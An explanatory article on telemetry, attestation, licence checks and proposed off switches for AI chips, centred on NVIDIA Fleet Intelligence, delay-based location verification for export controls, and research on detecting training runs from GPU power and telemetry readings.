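# Remote monitoring, licence checks and off switches in AI chips and servers

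## What are telemetry, licence checks and off switches in an AI server?

Companies train and run AI models on AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models need. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units). Data centres hold thousands of them, and the people who use them often rent them. Remote monitoring, licence checks and off switches could let another party learn what the chips are doing or decide whether they work.

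Telemetry is the measurements a machine records about itself and may send elsewhere, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. A licence check enables a function only if the machine holds a valid, signed permission. An off switch, often called a kill switch, lets someone other than the operator disable a chip. Telemetry from AI chips is ordinary commercial practice, while licence checks and off switches for them are mostly still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how ready they are, based on the published literature. Most of the ready ones monitor chips or work through administrative rules. Hardware off switches still need research and development.

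Much of the interest in these features comes from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, smugglers get round the restriction, and lawmakers want to know where chips are after they are sold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes adding a security processor to AI chips so that states could verify, or limit, how much computing goes into training a model. NVIDIA, the American company whose GPUs are at the centre of the dispute, wrote in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

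### The parts of the server

A small company might rent a server with eight GPUs for a month to train a language model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, using data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The company is the tenant, and the training run is its workload. The tenant rents from a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI accelerators.

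*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100, points out that a tenant's weights and data must be unencrypted in a GPU's memory for the GPU to work on them. The job can therefore be observed most fully from the chip itself. The chip also contains several small control processors, which run firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a device. According to an analysis by RAND, an American research institute, cited by Ansari, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit for the size of a training run), memory accesses and traffic to other chips. These counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces, so they would be weak evidence against an operator who wanted to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) contrasts on-chip monitoring with monitoring from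 outside, which has to infer the chip's behaviour from external signs, but calls the security problems of on-chip checks severe and unsolved.

The driver, the vendor's software that runs on the server's ordinary processors (CPUs) and passes jobs to the GPU, can control the GPU as well as monitor it. For example, the driver enforces a power limit on each GPU, and a GPU that hits its limit slows down. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists this limit among the readings that the company's monitoring software records.

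The driver runs within an operating system. If the neocloud rents out virtual machines, a program called a hypervisor runs underneath and divides the hardware among tenants, a position that gives it wide access. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor can leak data moving between the CPU and GPU unless the machine uses confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation and encryption to keep a workload's data from the machine's own operator. Gu and colleagues say that confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability, so whoever controls the host machine can still cut off a tenant's job at will.

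A host agent is a program that an administrator installs on the server to collect telemetry and send it to a monitoring service. NVIDIA (2026) publishes one for its Fleet Intelligence service. The agent reads the power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation and memory of each GPU, along with the state of the CPUs, disks and network. It can also serve these readings to other software on site.

Administrators can also reach a server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for remote administration that works even when the main operating system does not. Gu and colleagues list it as one way an attacker could access GPU settings. Locking down the operating system does not protect a tenant against access through the BMC, which belongs to the neocloud.

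Whoever runs the server's network can measure how much data leaves the server and where it goes, and can cut the connection. Telemetry for the vendor crosses this network on its way to the vendor's cloud service, which stores the readings and displays them on a dashboard. NVIDIA's service also checks whether a chip is genuine.

### Reporting, proving, checking and stopping

Four functions can use these parts. Reporting sends out measurements, such as how busy and hot a tenant's GPUs are and how much memory they have left. Proving identity or location gives an outsider evidence that a particular chip is genuine, or is roughly where its owner claims. A licence check compares a signed permission with a rule and returns yes or no. Disabling takes the chip out of service, while throttling slows it without turning it off.

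Ansari uses three classes (monitoring, verification and enforcement) and puts licensing in two of them. Checking a licence is better treated as separate from stopping the chip, because a failed check need not stop anything. Under offline licensing, a proposed scheme, a chip needs a renewable signed licence for full performance but no constant connection. The scheme could run in a form that gives the verifier "visibility but not veto power" (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

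Suppose someone disconnects the tenant's server from all outside networks halfway through the month. Reporting stops and a gap appears on a dashboard, but the training run continues. A request for proof of identity goes unanswered, which may arouse suspicion but doesn't stop the GPUs. An off switch that depends on a remote command doesn't work either, because the command can't reach the server. Only an expiring licence would still stop the chip, because the chip can't keep running after the licence runs out unless it receives a new one.

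A read-only function sends information out but does not change a clock speed, a power limit or a running program, so it cannot by itself end a job. NVIDIA claims on this basis that its monitoring service is harmless, writing that the agent is read-only and makes no changes to the host's configuration. According to the trade site TechSpot, NVIDIA may see one of its chips in a forbidden region, but the software gives the company no means of deactivating the chip.

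To stop the job, someone must be able to send a command or a rule to the server, where a component has to check who issued it and carry it out. Without that check, any intruder could stop the job. The hardware for throttling a GPU already exists, and it serves heat and power management. For example, an external "power brake" signal cuts a GPU's core clock speed by a factor of two or more when the board or the wider system runs short of power. NVIDIA's monitoring agent records how long the GPU is slowed this way but cannot control the braking. A remote off switch would give an outsider authority over such hardware, in a form that the operator could not simply disconnect.

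Two proposed designs, neither of them in a chip that a tenant can rent, put the control at a point that a job has to pass through. Ansari describes thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each blocking a piece of essential logic until it has verified a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guarantee processor that sits with the accelerator inside a tamper-proof enclosure and enforces a set of rules if its firmware requires it.

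A report can still lead people to end a job. If the neocloud objects to something in its own records, it can suspend the tenant's account, a power Ansari counts as already widely used. For a tenant on rented machines, this is the off switch that matters today, and it requires no special chip features. It doesn't work on a company that owns its servers, and a suspended customer can try another provider.

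### Signed firmware and attestation

Before sending its data, the tenant may want to know that the rented GPU is genuine and running the manufacturer's firmware. It cannot inspect the GPU in person, but it can check an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by the chip about its identity and the firmware and settings it is running. The account below combines the hardware steps that Gu and colleagues reconstructed with the checking procedure that NVIDIA describes.

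1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. The key is unique to that chip, nobody can alter it later, and only one security processor can read it. This is the root of trust, on which every later proof rests.
2. When the server starts, the driver passes firmware files to the GPU. NVIDIA has signed them digitally. A security processor on the chip checks the signatures and launches the firmware only if they are valid.
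3. Software on the server asks the GPU for measurements, which are in effect fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
4. The GPU signs these measurements with an attestation key, which derives from the identity fixed in the silicon.
5. The signed report goes to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA's own firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail.

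A pass shows the tenant that the chip is genuine and its firmware is a known version. It does not show what job the chip is running or what the firmware's writer intended. The result is reliable only if the chip's private key stays secret. If someone extracts the key, other chips can pose as that one and give a false location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this risk as the main security issue for this kind of location check.

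Signing also divides control of the chip between NVIDIA and the neocloud. The neocloud can decide which driver to install, but it cannot run its own GPU firmware, because the chip would reject it. NVIDIA can write firmware that the chip will accept, but on the H100 that firmware arrives through a driver that someone at the customer's end has installed. If NVIDIA ever put a licence check into firmware, the signature rule that blocks malicious firmware would also stop customers from installing a version without the check.

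Commercial chips already tie a function to a successful proof in confidential computing. When this feature is switched on, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This resembles a licence check, but it protects the tenant, whose data stays locked until the machine has shown what it is.

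Outsiders only partly understand this sequence because most of the relevant firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer much of it by intercepting traffic between software and chip and comparing the results with patents. They could not determine which of two security processors performs attestation. NVIDIA named one in a 2023 talk and the other in its patents.

### Who can see what

The operator is whoever runs the servers. In the example, this is the neocloud, but a company that trains on its own machines is its own operator. The neocloud may depend on someone else for the building and electricity. In April 2026, the landlord of a Malaysian data centre ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking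 of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

The table takes the rented server without confidential computing and with no vendor monitoring installed.

| Party | What it sees by default | What it could come to see | Can it stop the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Its own code, data and weights, and the readings of its GPUs | Proof of the chip's identity, if it requests attestation | Yes, its own |
| Cloud provider (here also the operator) | Chip-hours, type and arrangement of GPUs, power draw, network use | Data passing between CPU and GPU | Yes, by suspending the account or cutting power |
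| Chip vendor | Sales records and what it learns on site visits | Serial numbers, IP addresses, utilisation, memory use and link traffic, once someone enrols the server | Not through the monitoring agent |
| Government | Nothing from inside the server | Whatever the provider or vendor has to hand over | Only through an order to one of them |
| Intruder | Nothing | Whatever is visible from the part under attack | Yes, after taking over the host |

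The provider routinely records chip-hours and power for billing and fraud detection. It would have to act deliberately to read the tenant's data in transit, and the tenant has only the provider's word that this does not happen. A government has some options that don't involve the server. Ansari mentions infrared imaging, which can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

The vendor's row can change without the tenant's involvement. Whoever administers the operating system can install the agent, and NVIDIA offers the service to owners, operators and cloud tenants. If the neocloud controls the system, it decides whether to install the agent.

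### Optional, required or hidden

The same function can be an optional convenience or an obligation. NVIDIA described its monitoring software as opt-in and customer-installed when it presented it in December 2025. By November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware, relaying a Bloomberg report, added that participation was otherwise still voluntary. Then, on 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US export-control agency. This requirement is NVIDIA's condition of doing business with the neocloud. The neocloud's tenant has no contract with NVIDIA and may hear of the requirement only if the neocloud mentions it.

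A legal requirement would apply regardless of the seller's preference. The Chip Security Act bills, introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025 and described in an analysis from Fudan University, would require location verification for controlled chips. An earlier US rule, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, imposed reporting duties on developers of very large models and providers with very large clusters until it was revoked in January 2025.

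A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that the owner has not been told about. In the summer of 2025 a Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks, and the company's chief security officer denied that any backdoors existed, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In the same month, NVIDIA distinguished optional software under the user's control, which it supports, from control hardwired into the chip. The monitoring that it now demands of foreign neoclouds fits neither category, because it is software but is no longer optional for those customers. Its source code is published, and it cannot switch anything off.

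## What does today's monitoring software collect, and how does it locate a chip?

The best-documented monitoring service for AI chips is NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026. It is mainly a maintenance tool. Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs working together, and NVIDIA warns that a single hotspot, badly configured driver or subtle hardware fault can slow jobs and waste money. The service is also useful for export controls, because a dashboard that tracks the health of every GPU in a fleet amounts to a register of individual chips.

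The service records each server's internet address and a site label that the operator supplies. Either can be wrong, so the register doesn't prove where the chips are. Timing a signal to the chip and back gives better evidence. NVIDIA demonstrated a feature of this kind privately in 2025, but it is unclear whether customers can use it yet.

### From the GPU to NVIDIA's cloud

The operator installs a host agent on each GPU server. NVIDIA built the agent on GPUd, an open-source program that checks GPUs for faults, and publishes the agent's source code under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and reuse it.

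NVIDIA's *Architecture* page shows that readings pass through several layers of software before they reach the agent. The driver takes them from the GPU, and a software library called NVML makes them available to other programs. One of these is Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), NVIDIA's general tool for monitoring GPUs in data centres. DCGM collects the readings in a background process, and the agent fetches them from there. The agent adds readings about the rest of the server from the operating system and works out whether each component is healthy. If DCGM stops working, the agent loses much of its GPU data but can still report on the rest of the server.

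An operator can use all of this without sending NVIDIA anything. DCGM works on its own, and the agent has an offline mode that writes its results to files on the server. The agent exports readings to NVIDIA only after someone enrols the server. According to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide, the operator creates a token, which works like a temporary password, and gives it to the agent. The agent exchanges the token for its own credentials and stores them with the addresses of NVIDIA's servers. Unenrolling the server deletes the credentials and addresses, which stops the exports.

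The service monitors only enrolled GPUs, which limits its use for export controls because a smuggler has no reason to enrol a stolen or diverted one. At best, the register would show that a GPU a customer bought has never reported or has stopped reporting, and an investigator could then ask why. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the end of November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. NVIDIA runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud alone.

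### What the agent collects

NVIDIA publishes a list of the data the agent collects, with a reason for each item. The agent collects identifiers and configuration once per machine, or when they change, and the rest continuously. The table sorts the list into four groups.

| Group | Main items | NVIDIA's stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | GPU serial number and unique ID, machine ID, hostname, public and private IP addresses, network-card address, disk serial number | Keeping track of equipment, warranties and network access |
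| Configuration | GPU model and memory size, versions of the GPU firmware, driver and operating system, CPU type, disk layout, time of last boot | Finding incompatible or outdated software |
| Condition | Temperatures, memory errors, driver and hardware faults, errors on the links between GPUs | Finding parts that are failing |
| Activity | Clock speeds, power, energy, memory used, time lost to throttling, how busy each kind of circuit is, bytes sent and received | Tuning performance, planning capacity and billing |

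A GPU's serial number stays the same if someone moves the GPU to another machine, and the machine ID stays the same after a reboot. If a GPU reported from two customers' sites in one month, its serial number would show that it had moved, even though the hostname and IP address had changed.

The activity readings include measurements of the tensor cores, the circuits that carry out most of the multiplication in an AI model. The agent records the share of clock cycles in each sampling period in which any tensor core circuit is active. Separate readings cover integer, half-precision and double-precision arithmetic, which represent numbers in different ways. NVIDIA links the integer reading to inference with quantized models, whose numbers have been rounded to save memory, and the half-precision reading to training and inference.

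The agent also counts the bytes that each GPU sends and receives over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and over PCIe, which connects a GPU to the CPU and other devices. The counts don't include the data itself, and NVIDIA says that the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data.

"Machine telemetry" still includes a lot of information about how people use the machine. NVIDIA says the energy reading helps show which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes also list a reading called "Running PIDs". A PID is the number that the server's operating system gives to each running program. The notes don't specify whether the service receives a count of programs or a list of their PIDs.

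### How often it reports, and who can look

By default, the agent checks each component and exports the results once a minute, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide. The operator can set either interval to between one second and 24 hours. A separate process updates the inventory every hour. At the default rate, a GPU produces 1,440 readings of each measurement per day, so the eight GPUs that the tenant rents for a 30-day month produce 345,600 readings of tensor-core activity.

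The agent keeps its results on the server for 24 hours. NVIDIA's cloud keeps them for 365 days unless the customer chooses a different period, according to NVIDIA's *Settings* page. The tenant's readings could therefore remain in the cloud for most of a year after the rental ends. A long network failure would probably leave a permanent gap in that record, because the agent retries a failed export three times and each export normally covers only the last minute.

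Several organisations may see the data:

- **The customer** can use an online dashboard or download data with an access key, which NVIDIA offers for people who want to connect the service to their own software. Since version 1.6, this route has covered all of the service's data.
- **The cloud provider** may see information about machines that a tenant uses. Version 1.3 let providers set up their own alerts for tenants' machines. The provider and the tenant can't see each other's notification rules.
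- **NVIDIA** runs the cloud service that receives and stores the data. Its guides explain what customers can see and change, but they don't set out when NVIDIA's own staff may look at a customer's readings.

The last gap makes one press report hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware wrote in November 2026 that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. But by default the agent exports machine information that includes a public IP address, which usually reveals at least the country. Tom's Hardware may have been referring to more exact locations, or to customers who have turned off this part of the export.

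Customers can leave measurements, fault events, machine information or health checks out of the export, and can disable individual parts of the agent. A sample configuration from NVIDIA excludes the profiling component, which, judging by its name, is the source of the tensor-core readings. These options support the company's description of the data as "customer managed and customizable", but they make the software less suitable for compliance, since an operator with something to hide could use the same settings. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed specific enforcement procedures or penalties for neoclouds that must use the service.

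NVIDIA also wants to use some of the data to train models that predict which parts will fail. It says the service will continuously gather "anonymous signals and other metadata" about faults and errors across all installations. Pooling the data could help every customer, because one operator may see a rare fault only once while NVIDIA sees it at many sites. NVIDIA doesn't explain in the announcement how it makes the data anonymous, which would matter to a customer whose cluster is large or unusual enough to recognise from its hardware alone.

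### What "read-only" means here

NVIDIA describes the software as read-only, and customers can check this. They can have the agent write sample output to a file before they enrol a server, and they can read the source code to see whether the agent ever instructs the GPU to change anything.

The read-only limit applies only to the agent, though. DCGM, the software underneath it, also lets an administrator set a GPU's clock speeds and power limit. The agent only reads data from DCGM, but another program on the same server could use those controls if it had sufficient permissions. The read-only claim therefore describes how NVIDIA wrote this program, and a future version could behave differently. The customer would have to install that version, and its source code would presumably be public too.

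The agent's one function beyond reading data is to open a local connection through which testers can inject faults, presumably to check whether the alerts work. NVIDIA leaves this off by default, so the operator has to turn it on.

The readings can also be false even if the agent accurately reports what it receives. The agent runs on a server that the operator controls, and in the published design the GPU signs only its attestation evidence. The temperature, utilisation and memory readings arrive through ordinary software. This hardly matters for maintenance, because a customer looking for broken GPUs has no motive to falsify the readings. But they would be much weaker evidence if an inspector wanted to use them against the operator.

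### The daily integrity check

The integrity check is the part of Fleet Intelligence that relies on signatures from the chip. Every 24 hours, the agent starts the attestation procedure described earlier, and the operator can shorten this interval to as little as five minutes. Customers can also request a check at any time.

For each check, the agent gets a nonce, a random number used only once, from NVIDIA's servers. The GPU's signed reply has to include the nonce, which stops anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one. The agent sends the reply to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, and the pass or fail result appears on the dashboard under the server's status. The customer can also include the result in a report.

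A check may fail for an innocent reason, such as outdated firmware or a setting that someone changed by mistake. A pass confirms that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware responded that day, but the signed evidence doesn't include the GPU's location.

The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's two newest generations of data-centre chips. Fleet Intelligence can also monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but the check doesn't work on those chips. An H100 can produce signed attestation evidence when it runs confidential computing, so the hardware isn't the obstacle, and NVIDIA's announcement gives no reason for the restriction. Since version 1.4, the service has also accepted two still older generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace. For all three older generations, the dashboard shows the serial number that the server's software reported. Many of the chips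 in smuggling cases belong to these generations. Tom's Hardware, citing the non-profit research group C4ADS, describes A100 (Ampere), H100 (Hopper) and AD102-series (Ada Lovelace) GPUs moving along regional trade routes.

Customers who don't want to rely solely on NVIDIA to verify its own chips can use Intel's Trust Authority, which collects evidence from the NVIDIA driver and verifies it. Customers can run the verifier locally, but Intel says it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA's attestation service. NVIDIA therefore still determines what counts as a genuine chip with approved firmware.

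Version 1.5 added another kind of signature, for inventory reports. Customers can request a report as a PDF that NVIDIA signs digitally, which lets an auditor check that the file came from NVIDIA's service and hasn't been edited since. The signature doesn't guarantee that every entry is correct. If an operator gave the wrong site for a server, the signed report would contain the same error.

### Why an address or a label is weak evidence

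Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones", meaning machines in the same physical or cloud location. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory* guide, the zone's name is text taken from the agent's settings, and the dashboard shows "Unassigned" if the operator leaves it out. An operator can use this label to sort its own machines by building, but it gives an outsider no more assurance about where the machines are than an address the operator wrote on a form.

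The public IP address comes from the network, so it is a little harder to get wrong, but it identifies an internet connection rather than a chip. Companies often send traffic through a proxy (an intermediate server), which NVIDIA's agent supports, and the address may then be the proxy's. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) warn in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* that location checks based on IP addresses are easy to defeat with such tools.

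GPS is an unreliable way to locate a chip because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### How signal delay limits the distance

Delay-based location verification avoids these problems by relying on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends a nonce to the chip. The chip signs it and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

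In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km in total. Half of that was the outward journey, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the landmark. In general:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, but an inspector suspects it is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A signal sent through fibre from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 ms to reach Shenzhen and return. If the chip's reply arrives after 10 ms, the chip can't be in Shenzhen.

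The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance because many things can delay a reply, but nothing can make it travel faster than the signal. Cables don't run in straight lines, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. If a chip in the same building as the landmark took 10 ms to answer over a poor connection, the inspector would learn only that it was within 1,000 km. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies, but can't make a distant chip seem close.

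For the same reason, a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved. If the Kuala Lumpur chip took 40 ms to answer, it might be in China, or the network might be busy. The landmark can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply, which has the least added delay. If even that reply is slow, the inspector needs other evidence to tell whether the chip has moved.

A strict inspector might also assume a higher signal speed. Microwave links send signals through the air at almost 300 km per ms, the speed of light in a vacuum, so part of the route could be faster than fibre. The limit then becomes 50% looser:

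| Fastest reply | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |

Even on the stricter assumption, a 10 ms reply rules out Shenzhen in the example.

The signature shows that the answer came from the right GPU, because only that GPU has the private key needed to produce it. Without a signature, an operator could leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. That computer could still forward the question to Shenzhen and pass back the signed answer, but the delay from the longer journey would show that the GPU was not nearby. The nonce prevents the operator from collecting signed answers in advance. All of this depends on the chip's private key staying secret.

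The time the chip spends signing is part of the measured delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance at fibre speed. If signing took 20 ms, a chip next to the landmark would look as if it could be 2,000 km away. The inspector can subtract only the minimum time that signing could take. If the inspector subtracted too much, the calculated maximum distance would be too short, and a distant chip might pass.

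Using several landmarks locates a chip more precisely than using one. Each fast reply places the chip inside a circle around a landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. This doesn't give an exact position, and the overlap may still be large, but for export controls the usual question is which country the chip is in.

Showing that a chip in Kuala Lumpur is not in China is easy because China is so far away. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply in under 2 ms, including signing time, to rule out a chip just across the border. Ordinary network delays could easily use up that time, so the landmark has to be very close to the data centre, preferably with a good direct connection.

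This is why the method needs many landmarks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, estimated that a global system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the value of the chips. IAPS researchers also suggested that rolling out the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Existing cloud servers could replace some of the new landmarks and reduce the cost.

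### What tests have shown so far

Transformer reported in September 2025 that delay-based verification had worked in a demonstration with H100s, using servers in Google's cloud as landmarks. It didn't report how close the estimates came to the chips' true positions. The demonstration shows that the method can work with an older chip that Fleet Intelligence's integrity check excludes.

NVIDIA's own version became public in December 2025. TRT World reported that the company had demonstrated it privately and would offer it as an optional software update. It would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions and the communication delay to servers that NVIDIA runs. The company planned to start with Blackwell and was considering support for Hopper and Ampere. This plan is compatible with NVIDIA's statement that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, because the software would do the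 timing and the chip would contribute only a signature it can already produce.

The only public indication of the method's accuracy comes from press reports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, relaying a Reuters report, put its precision at about that of standard internet geolocation, which looks up an IP address in a database and usually identifies the right country but is often wrong about the city. Even at similar precision, a signed delay test is harder to fool than a database lookup. A proxy can easily mislead the database, but an operator would have to send signals faster than light or compromise the chip's key to fool the test. NVIDIA hasn't published test results showing how often its method gets the country wrong.

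It is also uncertain whether the delay-based location check has reached customers. As of August 2026, the release notes for Fleet Intelligence up to version 1.6 list many changes to alerts, charts and reports but no such check. NVIDIA may have added one since. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA hasn't specified how it will verify locations in the government audits of foreign neoclouds. If the audits rely on IP addresses and site labels, they will mostly catch mistakes and careless smugglers. NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites in person after delivery, which would let inspectors compare the serial numbers on the dashboard with the GPUs in the racks.

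## What can telemetry reveal about a user's workload?

Telemetry shows fairly directly how hard a tenant's GPUs are working. An observer has to infer anything more specific, such as whether the job is training or how large the model is, and more detailed inferences are less certain. Many of the best measurements date from 2026, because researchers who want governments to be able to limit large training runs need a way to recognise them.

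The table ranks the questions from easiest to hardest. The last column assumes readings taken by NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent at its default rate of once a minute, on machines whose operator isn't hiding anything.

| Question | Signals that help | What ordinary health telemetry shows |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips busy? | Utilisation, power, tensor-core activity | A direct answer |
| How many work together? | Traffic between GPUs, shared starts and stops | Usually a good estimate |
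| Training or inference? | Power, memory and utilisation, read every second or faster | A plausible guess, since published tests used faster readings |
| How much computing in total? | Arithmetic activity, number format, running time | A rough estimate, easily wrong by a factor of two |
| How large is the model? | Memory in use | A loose upper limit |
| Which architecture? | Fast sensor readings, detailed performance counters | At best, a resemblance to a known type |
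| What data, prompts or weights? | Close physical measurements, or a record of the model's internal choices | Nothing |

### Busy chips and groups of chips

The utilisation reading shows how much of the time a GPU has a program running on it. A GPU counts as busy even when most of its circuits are waiting for data, so high utilisation doesn't necessarily mean the chip is doing much work. According to NVIDIA, high memory activity with moderate activity in the processing units suggests that memory speed is limiting the job. Readings for graphics, video and double-precision arithmetic often let an observer distinguish a rendering job or a physics simulation from an AI model.

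To find out how many GPUs share a job, an observer can look for traffic on the links between them and for activity that rises and falls together. Every step of a typical large training run waits for the slowest GPU (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*), so a fault in one GPU slows all the others. If 1,024 GPUs start within the same minute and all go idle when one of them fails, they are almost certainly running one job. Readings taken once a minute are enough to show this pattern.

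The estimate can still be wrong, because the agent's NVLink byte counts don't show which GPU received the data, and two jobs that start together on neighbouring servers could look like one. Stronger proof of a cluster's size would need new hardware functions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss encrypted links between accelerators, which could help verify which chips are connected.

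### Telling training from inference

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, but training has extra stages. In the forward pass, the model processes data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the training program works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimiser then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it.

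In a large training run, the GPUs repeatedly compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, so their power draw has a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues built a simulation using published measurements of about one cycle per second. The computing phase fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Because the GPUs do this in step, the power draw of a whole data centre can swing, which grid operators treat as an engineering problem. Inference usually lacks this rhythm because requests arrive at different times and the mix of work keeps changing.

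The study closest to ordinary telemetry is Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. It covers 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the Blackwell B200 data-centre GPU. The researchers read nine built-in signals once a second: GPU and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. The workloads were training (867 runs, 421 of them disguised), inference (352 runs) and others such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining (185 runs).

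A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, labelled 30-second stretches of these runs as training or non-training with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked on a GPU model missing from its training data, as long as that data covered the other eight models.

NVIDIA's agent collects all nine quantities. A neocloud that set the agent to its fastest rate, once a second, would have roughly the same data as the researchers. At the default rate, it would have one reading for every sixty of theirs. It could still see average power and memory use, but not second-by-second changes.

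The 98.2% figure is also less impressive in continuous use. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of the 30-second stretches that contained no training. A day has 2,880 stretches, so at that rate a GPU that only served users would be wrongly flagged about 90 times a day. An inspector could wait for a long series of flags before acting, but that wouldn't solve the problem if the errors cluster in a few unusual jobs.

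#### Measuring from outside the chip

The readings in that study pass through software that the operator may control, so other researchers have measured power from outside the GPU. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer version of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings per second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity.

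Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The optimiser update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because the GPU's power dips briefly while it waits for memory. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers kept one reading in 256, but that still left about 39,000 readings a second, far more than a fleet dashboard records. The study doesn't show whether the result would hold on other GPU models.

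In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector on permitted work and had it flag everything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. The data were 23.4 hours of supply current recorded from one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. The detector found all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

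This method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idle periods, the detector raised an alarm almost the whole time the GPU was idle. That mistake is obvious, but if the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the detector could miss later training with no sign that anything was wrong.

A meter on the building's electricity supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every GPU. In a simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of such a meter's readings. Their detector followed the roughly one-second rhythm as it sped up and slowed down. They set it to give a false alarm in 1% of five-minute windows, or about three a day.

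Nobody has tested this result at a real facility, which is its main weakness. Because the detector responds to the rhythm rather than to training itself, other repetitive work can also set it off, including some large batches of inference. Batteries or other equipment that smooths the power supply could hide the rhythm completely.

All of these methods work only as long as training and inference look different. Ansari warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as they converge. Some training methods already combine them, because the model spends much of the run generating answers that the training program then scores.

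### Slow readings, shared GPUs and disguised work

The time between readings determines which patterns an observer can see. To follow a cycle that repeats once a second, a meter needs about two readings per second. In the facility simulation, detection of training was nearly perfect at that rate but fell to 33% at one reading per second. It also fell, to 32%, when the meter took frequent readings but averaged each over a full second.

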